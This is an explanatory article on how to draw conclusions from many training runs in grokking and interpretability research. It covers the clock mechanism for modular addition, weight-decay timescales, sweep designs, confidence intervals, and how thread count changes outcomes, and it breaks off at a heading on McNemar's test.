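# Population studies of trained networks: drawing conclusions from many seeds and training settings

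## Why one trained network is weak evidence

In a population study, researchers train many neural networks on the same task, anywhere from tens to thousands, and count how often a behaviour or a mechanism (the internal computation that produces a network's answers) appears among them. The networks differ in the random numbers they started from, in their training settings, or in both. Researchers do this because two networks with the same design and task can turn out differently. One may fail where the other succeeds, or both may succeed but compute the answer in different ways. Someone who has examined only one network cannot tell which of its features are typical.

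### What a run fixes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step, an update rule called the optimiser shifts the weights in a direction that reduces the error between the network's outputs and the correct answers for some examples. A *run* is one network trained once, and its result depends on a series of choices that papers often leave to an appendix. The right-hand column below lists the values that *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) used for most of its experiments on small transformers, the network design behind today's language models.

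| Choice | What it means | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random values from which training starts | Random |
| Data split | Which examples the network trains on and which stay hidden from it | Random for each run |
| Batch order | Which examples the optimiser uses together, and in what sequence | Groups of 512, or half the training set if that is smaller |
| Learning rate | How far the weights move at each step | 0.001 |
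| Schedule | How the learning rate changes during training | Rises over the first 10 steps, then stays constant |
| Weight decay | A steady pull of all weights towards zero | 1 |
| Stopping point | The number of steps after which training ends | 100,000 |

The *seed* is a number that fixes the random initial weights, data split and batch order. The *configuration* is the learning rate, schedule, weight decay and similar settings. Changing only the seed gives another run of the same kind, which may behave differently. The *population* is all the runs that a stated procedure for drawing seeds and configurations could produce, and one run is a sample of size one from it. It may not even be a random sample, because people usually tune the configuration until something works. Power and colleagues, for instance, tuned theirs on two of their tasks before running the rest.

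### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. For a modulus P, the inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to P − 1, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by P. There are only P² possible input pairs, so the whole task fits in a table. The experimenter trains the network on some of the pairs and holds out the rest. Training accuracy is the share of training pairs the network answers correctly, and held-out accuracy is the share of held-out pairs it answers correctly.

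The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4. A network that has only memorised its training pairs therefore does no better than chance on the held-out pairs, so high accuracy on them shows that it has learned some structure in the table. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, compare the task to the fruit fly because the networks are small enough to train by the thousand and to inspect weight by weight.

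Power and colleagues trained transformers on about a dozen tables of this sort, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97. In their best-known example, a network trained on half of the division table reached near-perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. Its held-out accuracy barely rose until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. They used the term *grokking* for generalisation to held-out data that comes long after the network has fitted its training data.

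That curve came from a configuration chosen to make the delay as striking as possible, with no weight decay and a budget of a million steps. Under the default budget of 100,000 steps, the same run would have looked like pure memorisation. Networks generalised only when the learning rate was within a range of about one order of magnitude. On a task about combining permutations, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the delay mostly vanished and the two accuracies rose together.

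### The clock mechanism

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that had grokked modular addition and found that it used a three-step algorithm built from sines and cosines, which they named Fourier multiplication. Later writers call it the clock.

1. **Place the inputs on a circle.** The network's first layer turns the number a into the cosine and sine of the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the *frequency*: it says how many times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to P. The other input, b, gets the same treatment.
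2. **Add the angles.** The network holds cosines and sines, not the angles themselves, so it needs the school identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The middle layers of the transformer supply the products.
3. **Read off the answer.** For every candidate answer c the last layer computes the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b, give or take a multiple of P, so the wrapping-around needs no extra work.

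For 8 + 7 modulo 12 with frequency 1, each unit is 30 degrees. The 8 is at 240 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87. The 7 is at 210 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. The angle-addition identities give the sum a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which is the point at 90 degrees. That point represents 3, the remainder when 15 is divided by 12.

The answer 3 scores 1, only slightly more than its neighbours 2 and 4, which score 0.87. At frequency 5, where each number is worth 150 degrees, 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives 3 a total of 2 and the best wrong answers a total of 1. This wider margin is why the trained networks use several frequencies at once. Nanda and colleagues calculate that, modulo 113, a wrong answer eight places from the correct one scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

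### From one network to thirty-two

Nanda and colleagues most closely analysed their "mainline" model, a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 input pairs for 40,000 steps, with learning rate 0.001 and weight decay 1. Every step used all the training pairs, so batch order had no effect. The network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in its outputs, and 433 of its 512 middle-layer neurons followed a simple formula in a single frequency. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the error sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered the error by 70%.

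This is strong evidence about one network. They then trained four more from other seeds, in the same configuration, and report three checks for each:

- The input and output weights again concentrated on a few frequencies, three in one network and four in each of the others. The sets differed between seeds.
- The cosine and sine of the summed angle fitted the matching neuron activity well, explaining between 92.7% and 99.3% of its variance.
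- Deleting the key frequencies raised the loss (the error measure used in training) from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing at random. Deleting all the others improved it.

All five networks had memorised their training pairs by around step 1,400, but they grokked at different times.

Another 27 networks came from other configurations. There is less evidence for each of these, mostly a list of key frequencies and measures of fit.

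| What changed | Networks | Key frequencies in each | Output variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data for training (40 to 90%) | 6 | 2 to 5 | 63.9 to 99.0% |
| Two layers instead of one | 5 | 3 to 5 | 84.0 to 91.8% |
| Modulus 53 | 5 | 3 to 4 | 88.5 to 98.2% |
| Modulus 109 | 5 | 4 to 5 | 95.2 to 98.5% |
| Dropout (random silencing of neurons) at rate 0.2 | 3 | 8 to 9 | 71.3 to 74.2% |
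| Dropout at rate 0.5 | 3 | 5 to 7 | 86.1 to 89.4% |

Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network trained with weight decay that generalises correctly implements some variation of the algorithm. "Some variation" is a loose description. The network trained on 80% of the data used two frequencies, and the formula explained under two thirds of its output variance. The conclusion also covers only networks that generalised. The 27 networks therefore exclude those trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs and those for modulus 53 at the original weight decay, which did not generalise. They also exclude networks for modulus 401, which generalised at once.

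### Four different claims

It is easy to generalize too quickly from "this network uses the clock" to "networks use the clock". There are at least four related claims here, and they require different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a mechanism *can* occur. One network is enough to establish this if the analysis is correct, as the mainline model does for the clock, so all the effort should go into checking the analysis. Later findings about other networks cannot overturn the result.

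A claim about the *share* of runs that produce a feature requires seeds drawn by a stated procedure, a count that includes every run, and a margin of error. For example, frequency 42 was a key frequency in two of the five networks that differed only in their seed, but five runs leave a very wide margin of error on how often training produces it. The clock appeared in all five networks, but that would still happen about one time in six if only 70% of runs produced it.

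Sampling an open-ended population can never establish that *all* runs of a stated kind share a mechanism, as the sentence about networks with weight decay claims. That would take a proof from the training procedure, or a population small enough to train in full. A single counterexample refutes the claim, provided the network belongs to the stated kind and its mechanism has been identified correctly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a possible counterexample, a one-layer transformer with its attention held constant (attention is the part that decides how much each input position contributes). It solved modular addition by what they call the pizza mechanism, which works from the average of the two input points. The wording of the kind matters here, because this network refutes the claim that all small transformers that learn modular addition use the clock,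 but not the same claim restricted to transformers with ordinary attention.

Last, a *setting* may change how often something occurs. With modulus 53, the networks of Nanda and colleagues never generalised at weight decay 1 but did at weight decay 5. Showing such an effect takes groups of runs that differ only in that setting, with several seeds in each group, because with one run per setting the seed could explain the whole difference. Pearce and colleagues used this design on a simpler task, deciding whether the first three digits of a string of thirty 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. They trained over a thousand networks, nine per configuration. Two settings would not have been enough to show the effect of weight decay, because the outcome changed three times as it increased: the networks first stayed stuck at memorising, then grokked, then generalised straight away, and finally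 learned nothing.

When a paper reports that networks never grok under some setting, it shows only that they didn't grok within the number of steps they were trained for. Nanda and colleagues report no grokking without weight decay or some other regularisation (a training pressure against overfitting). But the network behind Power and colleagues' division curve grokked without weight decay, after about 25 times as many steps as Nanda and colleagues gave their mainline model. The two results do not contradict each other, because the experiments differ in task, depth and batch size.

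### Why this matters for interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, and most of its readers want to know about more than the one network being studied. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that researchers in the field aim to make general claims but study particular "model instances", each with its own architecture, initial weights and training data. He also argues that they have no agreed account of which population these instances represent.

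The *universality hypothesis*, the idea that networks trained on similar data learn similar mechanisms, would justify generalizing from one network to many. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed a broad version for image networks. They had found curve detectors in four different architectures, but acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal. They wrote that if the hypothesis holds in its strongest form, researchers can catalogue mechanisms once and look them up in every new model, but if it is mostly false, researchers have to pick a handful of important models and start again whenever those change.

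Whether a finding from one trained network holds for others depends on the level of description. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) lists the key frequencies of four networks for addition modulo 113 that differ only in seed. One network uses 16, 30 and 56, another uses 11, 12 and 18, and the remaining two use four frequencies each. The same family of algorithms fits all four, but predicting one network's frequencies from another's would have given the wrong answer.

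Language models show a similar split. Trott compared nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models, and looked for attention heads (components that pass information between words) that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads emerged at about the same point in training in every seed, but their position in the network varied more. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports the same pattern for the heads that help the smallest Pythia model resolve ambiguous words. The timing of the behaviour was consistent, but the layer containing the key heads varied markedly. Even the broad design can differ between model families. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters handle numerical comparison, and finds one consistent circuit within the Qwen family but qualitatively different implementations elsewhere, so a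 study of a single Qwen model would have been a poor guide to the other families.

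## Choosing the population and the settings to vary

"60% of networks grok" has no definite meaning until the researchers say how they chose the networks. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) gives a simple example. It measures the *grok rate*, the share of runs that generalise within the allowed number of steps, for addition modulo 10 in networks of about 12,000 weights. All the runs trained on 80% of the table, and the settings differed only in weight decay. Without any decay, 20% of runs grokked. The rate rose to 27% with a decay of 0.01 and to 90% with a decay of 0.1, but no run grokked when the decay was 1. (The paper gives ten seeds per setting, but ten runs cannot produce a rate of 27%, so that figure must come from a different number of runs.)

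Pooling equal numbers of runs from all four settings gives a grok rate of 34%, while using only the two middle settings gives 58%. Each rate is correct for its own population, but neither is a property of the task.

A population needs a list or distribution of configurations, a number of runs for each, and a statement of what a new seed changes. Papers differ on that last point. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) drew a new data split for every seed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) used the same split throughout, so comparing its seeds does not measure how much the choice of training pairs matters.

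### Four ways to draw the runs

| Design | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Many seeds at one configuration | How often an outcome occurs in that configuration | Whether the rate survives any change of settings |
| Full grid, one run per cell | Roughly where the outcome changes as the settings change | How often a cell would turn out differently with another seed |
| Settings drawn at random for each run | The share of runs across a stated range, and broad trends | The rate at any one configuration |
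| Grid with several seeds per cell | How the rate changes with the settings, and whether one setting alters the effect of another | What happens between and beyond the chosen values |

Random sampling is useful when there are many settings and only a few of them matter. A grid with five values each of learning rate, weight decay and width takes 125 runs but tests only five learning rates, while 125 random draws test 125 of them. However, the results depend on the distribution the settings are drawn from. If a researcher draws weight decay uniformly between 0.001 and 1, about 90% of the runs have a decay above 0.1, compared with a third if the draws are uniform on a logarithmic scale. The range alone therefore doesn't define the population, and readers also need the distribution to interpret a percentage of runs.

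A grid with several seeds per cell can also mislead if most of the usable results come from a few cells. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used seven weight decays, six moduli and five seeds to test a prediction of when grokking sets in as networks get larger. Only 19 of the 42 combinations of decay and modulus gave both a prediction and an observed onset. Predicted and observed onsets agreed well across those 19, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But six of the 19 came from a single decay, no more than four came from any other, and none came from the strongest. The paper therefore concludes that the pooled result does not show that the prediction holds at every decay.

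### Learning rate, weight decay and schedule

The learning rate and weight decay act together, so it is risky to choose values for one without considering the other. Many grokking studies use an optimiser called AdamW, which applies *decoupled* weight decay. At each step it moves the weights to reduce the error on the training data, and separately shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion:

new weight = (1 − rate × decay) × old weight + step from the data

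If the data have no effect on a weight, only weight decay changes it, and after n steps the weight is (1 − rate × decay)ⁿ times its original size. When rate × decay is small, this is very close to e^(−n × rate × decay). The weight therefore falls to 1/e of its original size, or about 37%, after 1/(rate × decay) steps, which is called the decay timescale.

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2, the decay multiplies each weight by 0.998 at every step, which gives a timescale of 500 steps. Lowering the weight decay to 0.1 changes the factor to 0.9999 and the timescale to 10,000 steps. A run of 40,000 steps therefore lasts 80 timescales with the higher decay and four with the lower. The mainline model of Nanda and colleagues, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, trained for 40 timescales.

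The timescale matters for grokking because some changes to the weights alter the answers to held-out pairs without altering any answer on the training pairs. Once the network has fitted its training data, only weight decay moves the weights in those directions, and it gradually removes whatever the random initial weights left there. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) proves this for linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. The time required is the timescale multiplied by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the leftover part must shrink. A hundredfold reduction takes 4.6 timescales, which is 2,300 steps at decay 2 but 46,000 steps at decay 0.1. An experimenter who stopped at 40,000 steps would count the network with decay 0.1 as a failure.

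Kim also tested the prediction on modular addition, where the delay was almost exactly proportional to the predicted timescale. The theory does not cover networks that learn new features, Adam-type optimisers, or grokking without weight decay, which Power and colleagues observed.

Raising the learning rate speeds up both the fitting and the shrinking, until the steps become so large that training is unstable. Raising the decay speeds up only the shrinking, so it also changes the balance between the two. In Truong and colleagues' results, the learning rate mostly changed how quickly the network grokked, while the decay also changed the total size of the weights when it did. At decay 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold, but the size of the weights at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. Raising the decay from 0.3 to 1 to 3 reduced that size from about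 63 to 55 to 49.

They then held the total weight size fixed during training. The networks still grokked, but those with larger weights took longer, by a factor of about 19 across the range tested. This is better evidence than the correlation alone that weight size controls the timing, though the effect changed when they added layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals.

The schedule also affects how much weight decay shrinks the weights, because the total shrinkage depends on the decay coefficient multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The ten-step warm-up in Power and colleagues' configuration barely changes that sum. A linear decline to zero halves it, and the last tenth of the run then contributes just 1% of the total. A network that is still memorising at that point has little chance of changing, even though thousands of steps may remain. Two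 runs with the same peak learning rate, decay coefficient and length can therefore undergo very different amounts of shrinkage. If the schedule stretches with the run, changing the run's length also changes the learning rate at a given step, and so the shrinkage.

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) gives a simple model of how weight decay and the steps from the data together determine weight size. At each step, decay multiplies the squared size by the square of the decay factor, and the step from the data adds the square of the learning rate. At a constant rate, the two effects balance when the typical weight is about the square root of rate/(2 × decay). In this model, the product of rate and decay sets how quickly the weights approach their final size, and the ratio of rate to decay sets that size. The model assumes that steps from the data are always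 the same size and at right angles to the current weights, and the paper warns that it does not accurately predict real training. Using it to match configurations in a grokking study without checking the weights would therefore be a mistake.

### Coupled and decoupled decay

The older form of weight decay, *coupled* L2 decay, adds decay × weight to the gradient (the correction computed from the training error) before the optimiser processes it. This gives the same result as decoupled decay under plain gradient descent, but the two differ under other optimisers, sometimes by a lot.

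*Momentum*, a common addition to gradient descent, carries a fraction β of each step over into the next. With coupled decay, it carries over the shrinking too. Each pull towards zero eventually totals 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β) times its original size, so the timescale becomes (1 − β)/(rate × decay). At the usual β of 0.9, coupled decay shrinks the weights ten times as fast as decoupled decay with the same settings.

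Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. Coupled decay is divided by the same measure, so weights with small gradients shrink more strongly than those with large ones, and the network has no single timescale. "Adam, weight decay 0.001" is therefore an incomplete description of a configuration unless it also includes the form of decay.

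### Thousands of configurations, one seed

In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays. The learning rates ranged from 0.1 to 100 and the weight decays from 0.000005 to 0.002, both evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each network had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and trained for 24,000 steps. The team used gradient descent without momentum, so the form of weight decay made no difference.

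A run counted as grokking if both training and held-out accuracy exceeded 90% at the end, and as memorising if only training accuracy did. If training accuracy had exceeded 90% earlier but no longer did at the end, the run counted as forgetting. The remaining runs counted as not fitting. The grokking label did not require a delay between fitting the training data and generalising, so it could include networks that generalised straight away.

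At low decay, the boundary between memorising and grokking lay close to rate × decay = 0.00011, a timescale of about 9,200 steps, so networks grokked if the run lasted at least 2.6 timescales. In the networks that grokked, the step at which held-out accuracy first reached 10% was also roughly proportional to the timescale. With decay above about 0.0008, networks could not keep their fit to the training data, and very high learning rates made training unstable. A smaller grid of 1,890 transformers gave a similar map, with the boundary at a run length of about one timescale.

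All 7,560 networks started from the same initial weights and trained on the same 368 of the 529 pairs. The transformer grid reused that split, also with a single model seed. Pracher and colleagues made this unusual split by choosing 16 of the 23 possible values of a − b (modulo 23) and training on every pair with those differences. The training set had no pairs with a difference of 8, for example, whereas a random split would normally include some pairs with every difference.

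The grid is good evidence about how learning rate and decay affect training from this one start. Neighbouring learning rates differ by only 9%, so the boundary's position is clear. But every run uses the same seed and data split, so the grid cannot be used to estimate a grok rate for any cell, or how far the boundary would move with different training pairs.

The overall grok rate across all 7,560 runs would not be very informative either, because it depends on where the grid stops. Extending the grid to learning rates ten times lower, at the same spacing, would add about 2,500 runs. According to the fitted boundary, none of them would grok, so the overall grok rate would fall by a quarter.

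Using a new seed and split for every cell would have required no extra runs. The boundary would probably have looked speckled, with memorising and grokking networks mixed together, and the width of the speckled band would have roughly indicated how much the start matters. The drawback is that neighbouring networks would then differ in seed as well as settings.

Pearce and colleagues instead trained nine networks for every configuration because, as they put it, training is noisy. Pracher and colleagues could have done the same with their 7,560 runs by keeping only every third learning rate and every third decay. They would then have had 840 cells with nine networks in each, enough to distinguish a cell where nearly every network groks from one where about half do.

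The design of Pearce and colleagues' sweep transfers better than its settings. They used the string of 1s and 0s as their task, not modular addition, and they used L1 decay, which pulls large and small weights towards zero with equal force. A weight that gets no gradient from the data therefore reaches zero in a finite number of steps instead of shrinking by a constant proportion at each step, so the timescale derived above does not apply.

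### Comparing architectures with different settings

An architecture comparison is confounded if each architecture has its own optimiser and weight decay, because either could explain the difference. Manir and Rupa showed how much the answer can change when they compared a transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers, on addition modulo 97 with 20% of the pairs for training. They measured the delay from 99% training accuracy to 99% held-out accuracy.

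In their early runs, the transformer's delay was 2.18 times as long as the MLP's. They traced much of this difference to inconsistent settings. The ratio fell to 1.11 with what they call matched configurations, but rose to 1.90 after they tuned weight decay separately for each architecture. The table gives details of the last two comparisons, and each mean is over five seeds. The timescales follow from the formulas above, assuming coupled decay for the MLP.

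| | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Gradient descent, momentum 0.9 | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| "Matched" decay | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Timescale | 6,700 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Mean delay (standard deviation) | 45,600 (5,550) | 50,800 (22,565) |
| Best decay | 0.001 | 5 |
| Timescale | 3,300 steps | 200 steps |
| Mean delay (standard deviation) | 26,800 (6,419) | 50,800 (38,745) |

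"Matched" here means each architecture was trained with settings that usually work for it. The optimisers, learning rates and decays all differed, so the small gap does not isolate the effect of architecture. Manir and Rupa acknowledge this as an open problem. A cleaner design would train both architectures with both optimisers, even if one of the four combinations worked badly, and include several decays for each.

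The numerical value of the decay is also a poor guide to its strength. Manir and Rupa say that the transformer needs 5,000 times stronger decay than the MLP. But the MLP's learning rate is 30 times higher, and momentum makes its coupled decay ten times faster, so the decay timescales differ by a factor of only about 17.

I would not treat 1.90 as the true architecture gap either. Manir and Rupa chose a decay of 5 for the transformer after trying six values with three seeds each. The transformer's mean delay at that decay was 24,000 steps in the trial but 50,800 in the five-seed comparison, the same as at decay 1, so the ratio rose only because the MLP became faster. Choosing the best of several noisy averages tends to favour a lucky one, so the final comparison should use new seeds. With this much variation among five transformers, chance could also easily produce a gap of this size.

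Other results in the same study depend just as much on the configuration. Of five four-layer MLPs with the GELU activation function (the function each neuron applies to its input), none grokked at width 256, learning rate 0.01 and decay 0.002, but all five did at width 512, learning rate 0.03 and decay 0.0005. With the ReLU activation function, two of five grokked in the first configuration and all five in the second, where they took over four times as long as the GELU networks. Neither "four-layer networks fail to grok" nor "GELU is faster" holds across both configurations. Width, learning rate and decay all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which of them was responsible.

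### Changing only the learning rule

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, asked whether the learning rule affects how many neurons a network uses. Their term "learning rule" covers both the method that computes a correction for each neuron and the optimiser that turns the correction into a weight change. The runs they compared had the same data split and initial weights, so neither could explain a difference between runs. Most comparisons used three seeds.

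The standard networks learned addition modulo 31 with Adam and coupled decay. The alternative rule rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received a correction of the same size, but kept each correction's direction. The other settings stayed the same.

To measure the result, they squared the sum of the sizes of the neurons' outgoing weights and divided it by the sum of the squared sizes. This effective number of neurons is 256 if all 256 neurons have equally large outgoing weights, and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. It rose from about 154 under the standard rule to 254 under the alternative, while held-out accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Tests of the networks' frequencies and outputs found the same Fourier-based algorithm in both groups and no sign of the pizza mechanism.

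Coupled decay explained the difference. For neurons with small gradients, the decay term outweighed the gradient and left them nearly unused. Sager and colleagues got the same spread-out networks when they rescaled only the decay for each neuron. When they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay, the networks stayed concentrated. These controls are more convincing than comparing two off-the-shelf optimisers, which usually differ in several ways.

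The choice of settings to vary could easily have hidden this effect. Across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, the effective share of neurons stayed between 53% and 63%. Seven of the eight other optimisers tested gave shares between 47% and 61%. A study of hundreds of networks from that grid might have concluded that modular addition always produces concentrated networks, when the concentration depended on something all the runs had in common.

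### A design for 300 runs

Suppose a researcher has enough compute for 300 runs and wants to know how weight decay affects the grok rate of a small transformer on addition modulo 113. Every run uses the same architecture, 30% of the data for training, AdamW, a constant learning rate and a limit of 40,000 steps. The margins of error below are rough 95% margins for a cell where half of the networks grok.

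| Layout | Margin in one cell | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 configuration, 300 seeds | ±6 percentage points | All evidence about the effect of settings |
| 15 configurations, 20 seeds each | ±22 points | Small differences between cells, and the exact boundary |
| 30 configurations, 10 seeds each | ±31 points | All but large differences between individual cells |
| 300 configurations, 1 seed each | No estimate | The grok rate of any single cell |

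For this question I would choose 15 configurations with 20 seeds each. Three learning rates and five decays, each twice the one before, give these timescales in steps:

| Learning rate | Decay 0.25 | Decay 0.5 | Decay 1 | Decay 2 | Decay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.002 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 |

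The timescales of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps each appear three times, with a different combination of learning rate and decay each time. If only the timescale matters, the three cells that share a timescale should have similar grok rates. If their grok rates differ clearly, the learning rate or the decay must have an effect beyond setting the timescale. A grid that varied decay at a single learning rate could not distinguish these possibilities.

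The researcher should start with a few pilot runs to check that the grid includes cells where most networks grok and cells where few do. The results should exclude these runs, because the researcher used them to choose the range.

The study can use the same 20 seeds in every cell or a different seed for each of the 300 runs. Reusing the seeds makes comparisons between cells more precise, as the next section explains, but the whole study then contains only 20 sets of initial weights and 20 data splits. Using 300 different seeds gives a better estimate of the overall grok rate across the grid. I would reuse the 20 seeds here because the question is about the effect of decay.

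The best layout depends on the question. A study of how often the clock appears in one standard configuration should use all 300 runs on that configuration. If nobody knows which settings lead to grokking, it makes sense to use perhaps 60 runs on 60 widely spaced configurations, each with a new seed, and then run 20 seeds on each of the 12 most informative ones. Varying more settings quickly reduces the number of seeds per cell. For example, adding a second schedule to the 15-cell grid would leave only ten seeds per cell.

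## How many runs are needed and how to pair them

Twenty seeds per configuration, as in the design above, give only a rough estimate of the grok rate. Researchers usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of studies.

### Margins of error for a grok rate

The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval takes the observed rate p from n runs, and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly for small samples with rates near 0 or 100%, which are common in grokking studies. If 9 of 10 runs grok, the interval is 71% to 109%. If all ten grok, it is 100% to 100%, even though ten runs are too few to determine the true rate exactly.

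The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed rate, and it calculates the standard deviation from the possible true rate, not the observed one. Suppose the true rate is 60%. The rate observed in ten runs then has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or 15.5 percentage points. An observed rate of 90% is 30 points away, just within the limit of 30.4, so 60% belongs in the interval. A true rate of 59% just misses. These formulas give both ends directly, with z = 1.96:

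centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 of 10, the centre is 78.9% and the half-width is 19.3 points, so the interval runs from about 60% to 98%.

| Runs | Half of them grok | 90% grok | None grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 to 76% | 60 to 98% | 0 to 28% |
| 20 | 30 to 70% | 70 to 97% | 0 to 16% |
| 30 | 33 to 67% | 74 to 97% | 0 to 11% |
| 100 | 40 to 60% | 83 to 94% | 0 to 4% |
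| 300 | 44 to 56% | 86 to 93% | 0 to 1.3% |

Comparing two configurations takes more runs than these intervals might suggest, because both rates are uncertain. If one configuration has a true grok rate of 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly this many separate runs in each group:

| Grok rate in the other configuration | Runs per configuration |
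|---|---|
| 60% | 390 |
| 70% | 93 |
| 80% | 39 |
| 90% | 20 |

With ten separate runs per group, even large gaps can be due to chance. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that chance alone would divide the successes between two groups at least as unevenly as observed. For groups of ten, that probability falls below 5% only when the success rates differ by at least 50 or 60 percentage points.

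Continuous measurements, such as final loss, carry more information than yes-or-no results. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends 29 runs of each method to detect that one beats the other in 75% of comparisons, with a 5% risk of missing the difference.

All these figures assume independent runs. Three hundred runs that reuse 20 seeds do not count as 300 independent runs, and neither do 300 neurons from one network.

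### Mechanisms that never appear

If a mechanism occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a researcher needs enough runs to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 5% or less. For a mechanism present in 5% of runs, that takes 59 runs, because 0.95⁵⁸ is slightly above 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁹ is below it.

| Share of runs with the mechanism | Runs to see it once | Runs to see it twice |
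|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The last column matters because a single unusual network could be a mistake in the analysis. A single case also gives only a rough estimate of how common a mechanism is. For example, one case in 59 runs gives a Wilson interval of 0.3% to 9%.

The same formula applies when an outcome never appears. If none of n runs shows it, the 95% upper limit on its share of runs is about 3/n once n is larger than about 30. If the pizza mechanism appeared in none of a hundred runs, it could still occur in up to 3% of runs. Smaller samples need the full formula. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained in one configuration all used the clock, but an alternative could still occur in up to 45% of runs.

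Only networks that the researchers have analysed count towards n. If a quarter of runs grok, and 5% of those use a rare mechanism, only 1.25% of all runs will show it. Researchers then need 239 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, rather than the 59 they would need if every run grokked.

### Changing the thread count

A seed fixes the random choices in a run but not the rounding errors in its arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that when a processor splits up a long sum to compute it in parallel, the total depends on the order in which it combines the parts.

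In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Yoshiyuki Ootani tested if such tiny differences can determine whether a network groks. The network was a two-layer transformer with 11,856 weights, already trained on a small amount of web text. Ootani trained it further on modular arithmetic with moduli up to 10. The tasks ranged from a + b to combinations of four inputs such as a × b + c × d. A run counted as grokking if its best held-out accuracy reached 70%.

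The weight-decay sweep in the previous section used this network. With ten seeds, the Wilson interval for the 20% grok rate without decay is 6 to 51%. The sweep is therefore good evidence that the rate rises to 90% at a decay of 0.1, but it shows no clear difference between decays of 0 and 0.01. Mean best held-out accuracy was also nearly the same at those two decays (42% and 40%).

The puzzling 27% rate at a decay of 0.01 may come from a larger set of runs. Ootani ran 300 seeds at this decay for the thread test, and 81 of them, exactly 27%, grokked with four threads. Eight of 30 runs would also round to 27%.

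In that test, Ootani trained the network on addition modulo 10 and changed only the number of processor threads, the parallel streams that share the work. Each of the 300 seeds was run with one, four and 16 threads. Four and 16 threads gave identical results, so the useful comparison is between one and four.

| | Grokked with four threads | Failed with four threads |
|---|---|---|
| Grokked with one thread | 53 | 21 |
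| Failed with one thread | 28 | 198 |

The number of networks that grokked barely changed, from 74 with one thread to 81 with four, but 49 of the 300 seeds had a different outcome. Seed 57 fell from 80% held-out accuracy to 0%, and seed 132 rose from 25% to 100%.

### McNemar's test

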